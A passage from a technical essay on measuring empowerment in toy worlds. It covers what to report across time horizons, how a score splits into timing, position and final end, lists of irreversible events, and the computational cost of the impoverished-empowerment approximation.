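For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that operators could run on logs. It compares how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy it by chance. These two rates give a lower bound, in bits, on how much the course of events reveals about the person's goal. But each log covers a finite window, and they acknowledge that their method can't cover goals that must hold forever, such as never losing control. If the fuse in the building lasted a thousand steps, people could reach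 the room they wanted in a hundred ten-step windows in a row, and the logs would show no problem until the fuse ran out.

### What to report

Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. They describe staying alive across larger scales of space and time as "multiscale empowerment maximization", but they give no rule for weighing one scale against another, so their paper doesn't settle whether an agent should enter the building or the fork. They also expect more empowerment to go with more integrity on average. The doomed building is an exception at every horizon up to ten, because it has three bits of empowerment but no integrity, unless the fuse counts as ageing.

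Reporting the whole curve of Eₙ, from one step to the longest computable horizon, avoids choosing the weights. The curve would show the reversal at step 11 and the slower crossing between the person and the advisor. However, it can't be reliably extrapolated past its last point, as the fuse on an open grid showed. A report should therefore state its longest horizon and make no claim about later ones, except where the agent has a true pause, which guarantees that the score can't fall.

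Splitting each score into timing, position while alive, and which end the agent reaches shows what its bits consist of. In the building with two exits, the split showed that little of the ten-step score came from the permanent choice of exit.

In noisy worlds, however, the split may not be unique. Suppose an agent has four actions, each with two equally likely results. The first leads to living state 1 or end 1, the second to living state 2 or end 2, the third to either living state, and the fourth to either end. Empowerment is one bit, and the agent can achieve it in more than one way.

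| Actions used equally often | Timing | Position while alive | Which end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third and fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An algorithm could return either split, or something in between, depending on its starting point. It is safer to report the agent's capacity to choose its final end as a separate figure, maximised on its own, because that figure has only one value.

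Both the curve and the split should come with a list of the irreversible events in the model and the latest time at which each can happen. For the fuse with seven rooms, the list would show that the run ends by step 11 whatever the agent does, and that it has only one possible end. A reader could then see that a ten-step score stops just short of that end. When the end happens by chance, there is no latest time, but the list can give the step by which the agent's best chance of survival falls below 1%. That is step 44 if the agent survives each step with probability 0.9, step 459 at 0.99 and step 4,603 at 0.999.

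Making such a list requires judging which events count as irreversible. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest grading events by the time and energy needed to undo them, so that breaking a glass jar ranks far above taking off its lid. The list should also include events that give control back, such as the train doors opening, with the earliest time each could happen. It can contain only events the modeller knows about, so it would omit a fuse the modeller hasn't noticed.

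A report that gives only one horizon should use one that ends after the latest event on the list if the question is who decides the outcome. If the question is whether someone can hold out until help comes, the horizon should end when help is due.

### What a long horizon costs

With five actions, computing the whole curve up to ten steps takes about 12.2 million sequences, only a quarter more than the 9,765,625 needed for the last point alone, so reporting the shorter horizons as well adds little computation. Long horizons require this much computation only when the world is noisy. In a deterministic world, one can work out the reachable states step by step instead of listing every sequence, which for a maze with a hundred cells means checking at most 500 moves per step.

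In 2011, Anthony and colleagues proposed a shortcut called *impoverished empowerment*, which builds long sequences out of short blocks. Salge and colleagues describe it in their survey.

1. List all the sequences of a manageable length, such as five steps.
2. Keep only a few of them, those that contribute most to empowerment. If several lead to the same state, keep one.
3. Start again from the states that the kept sequences lead to, and add another block.

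With five actions, a five-step block has 3,125 possible sequences. If only ten are kept after each block, reaching ten steps takes 3,125 + 10 × 3,125 = 34,375 sequences instead of nearly ten million, and reaching a hundred steps takes about 600,000. Salge and colleagues add that a little noise improves the selection. Two sequences that end in neighbouring cells would otherwise count as much as two that end far apart. Noise makes the results of sequences that end close together overlap, so the method favours sequences that lead to different parts of the world.

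The method's weakness is that it selects endpoints based only on the current block. Suppose we apply it to the building with two exits, using blocks of five steps, keeping four endpoints after each block and breaking ties at random. At step 10 there are nine endpoints that all contribute equally, so the method is no more likely to keep the second exit than a room that is about to disappear. It keeps the second exit with probability 4/9. Otherwise, all the endpoints it keeps lead to the same end, and its estimate from step 11 on is zero instead of one bit.

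In a deterministic world, the method can miss states that an agent can reach, but every state it finds is reachable. If it finds two different end states, the agent can choose between them. The agent may also have a choice when the method finds only one, because the method may have discarded others.

One can calculate the lasting choice directly in a world with exactly two ends. If the agent can react to what it sees, the capacity depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities with which it can bring about the first end, because ways of acting with probabilities in between don't increase the capacity. Value iteration finds both probabilities, even over thousands of steps. In the fork with unreliable steering they are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the 0.531 bits calculated earlier. With three or more ends, the highest and lowest probabilities are no longer enough to determine the capacity.
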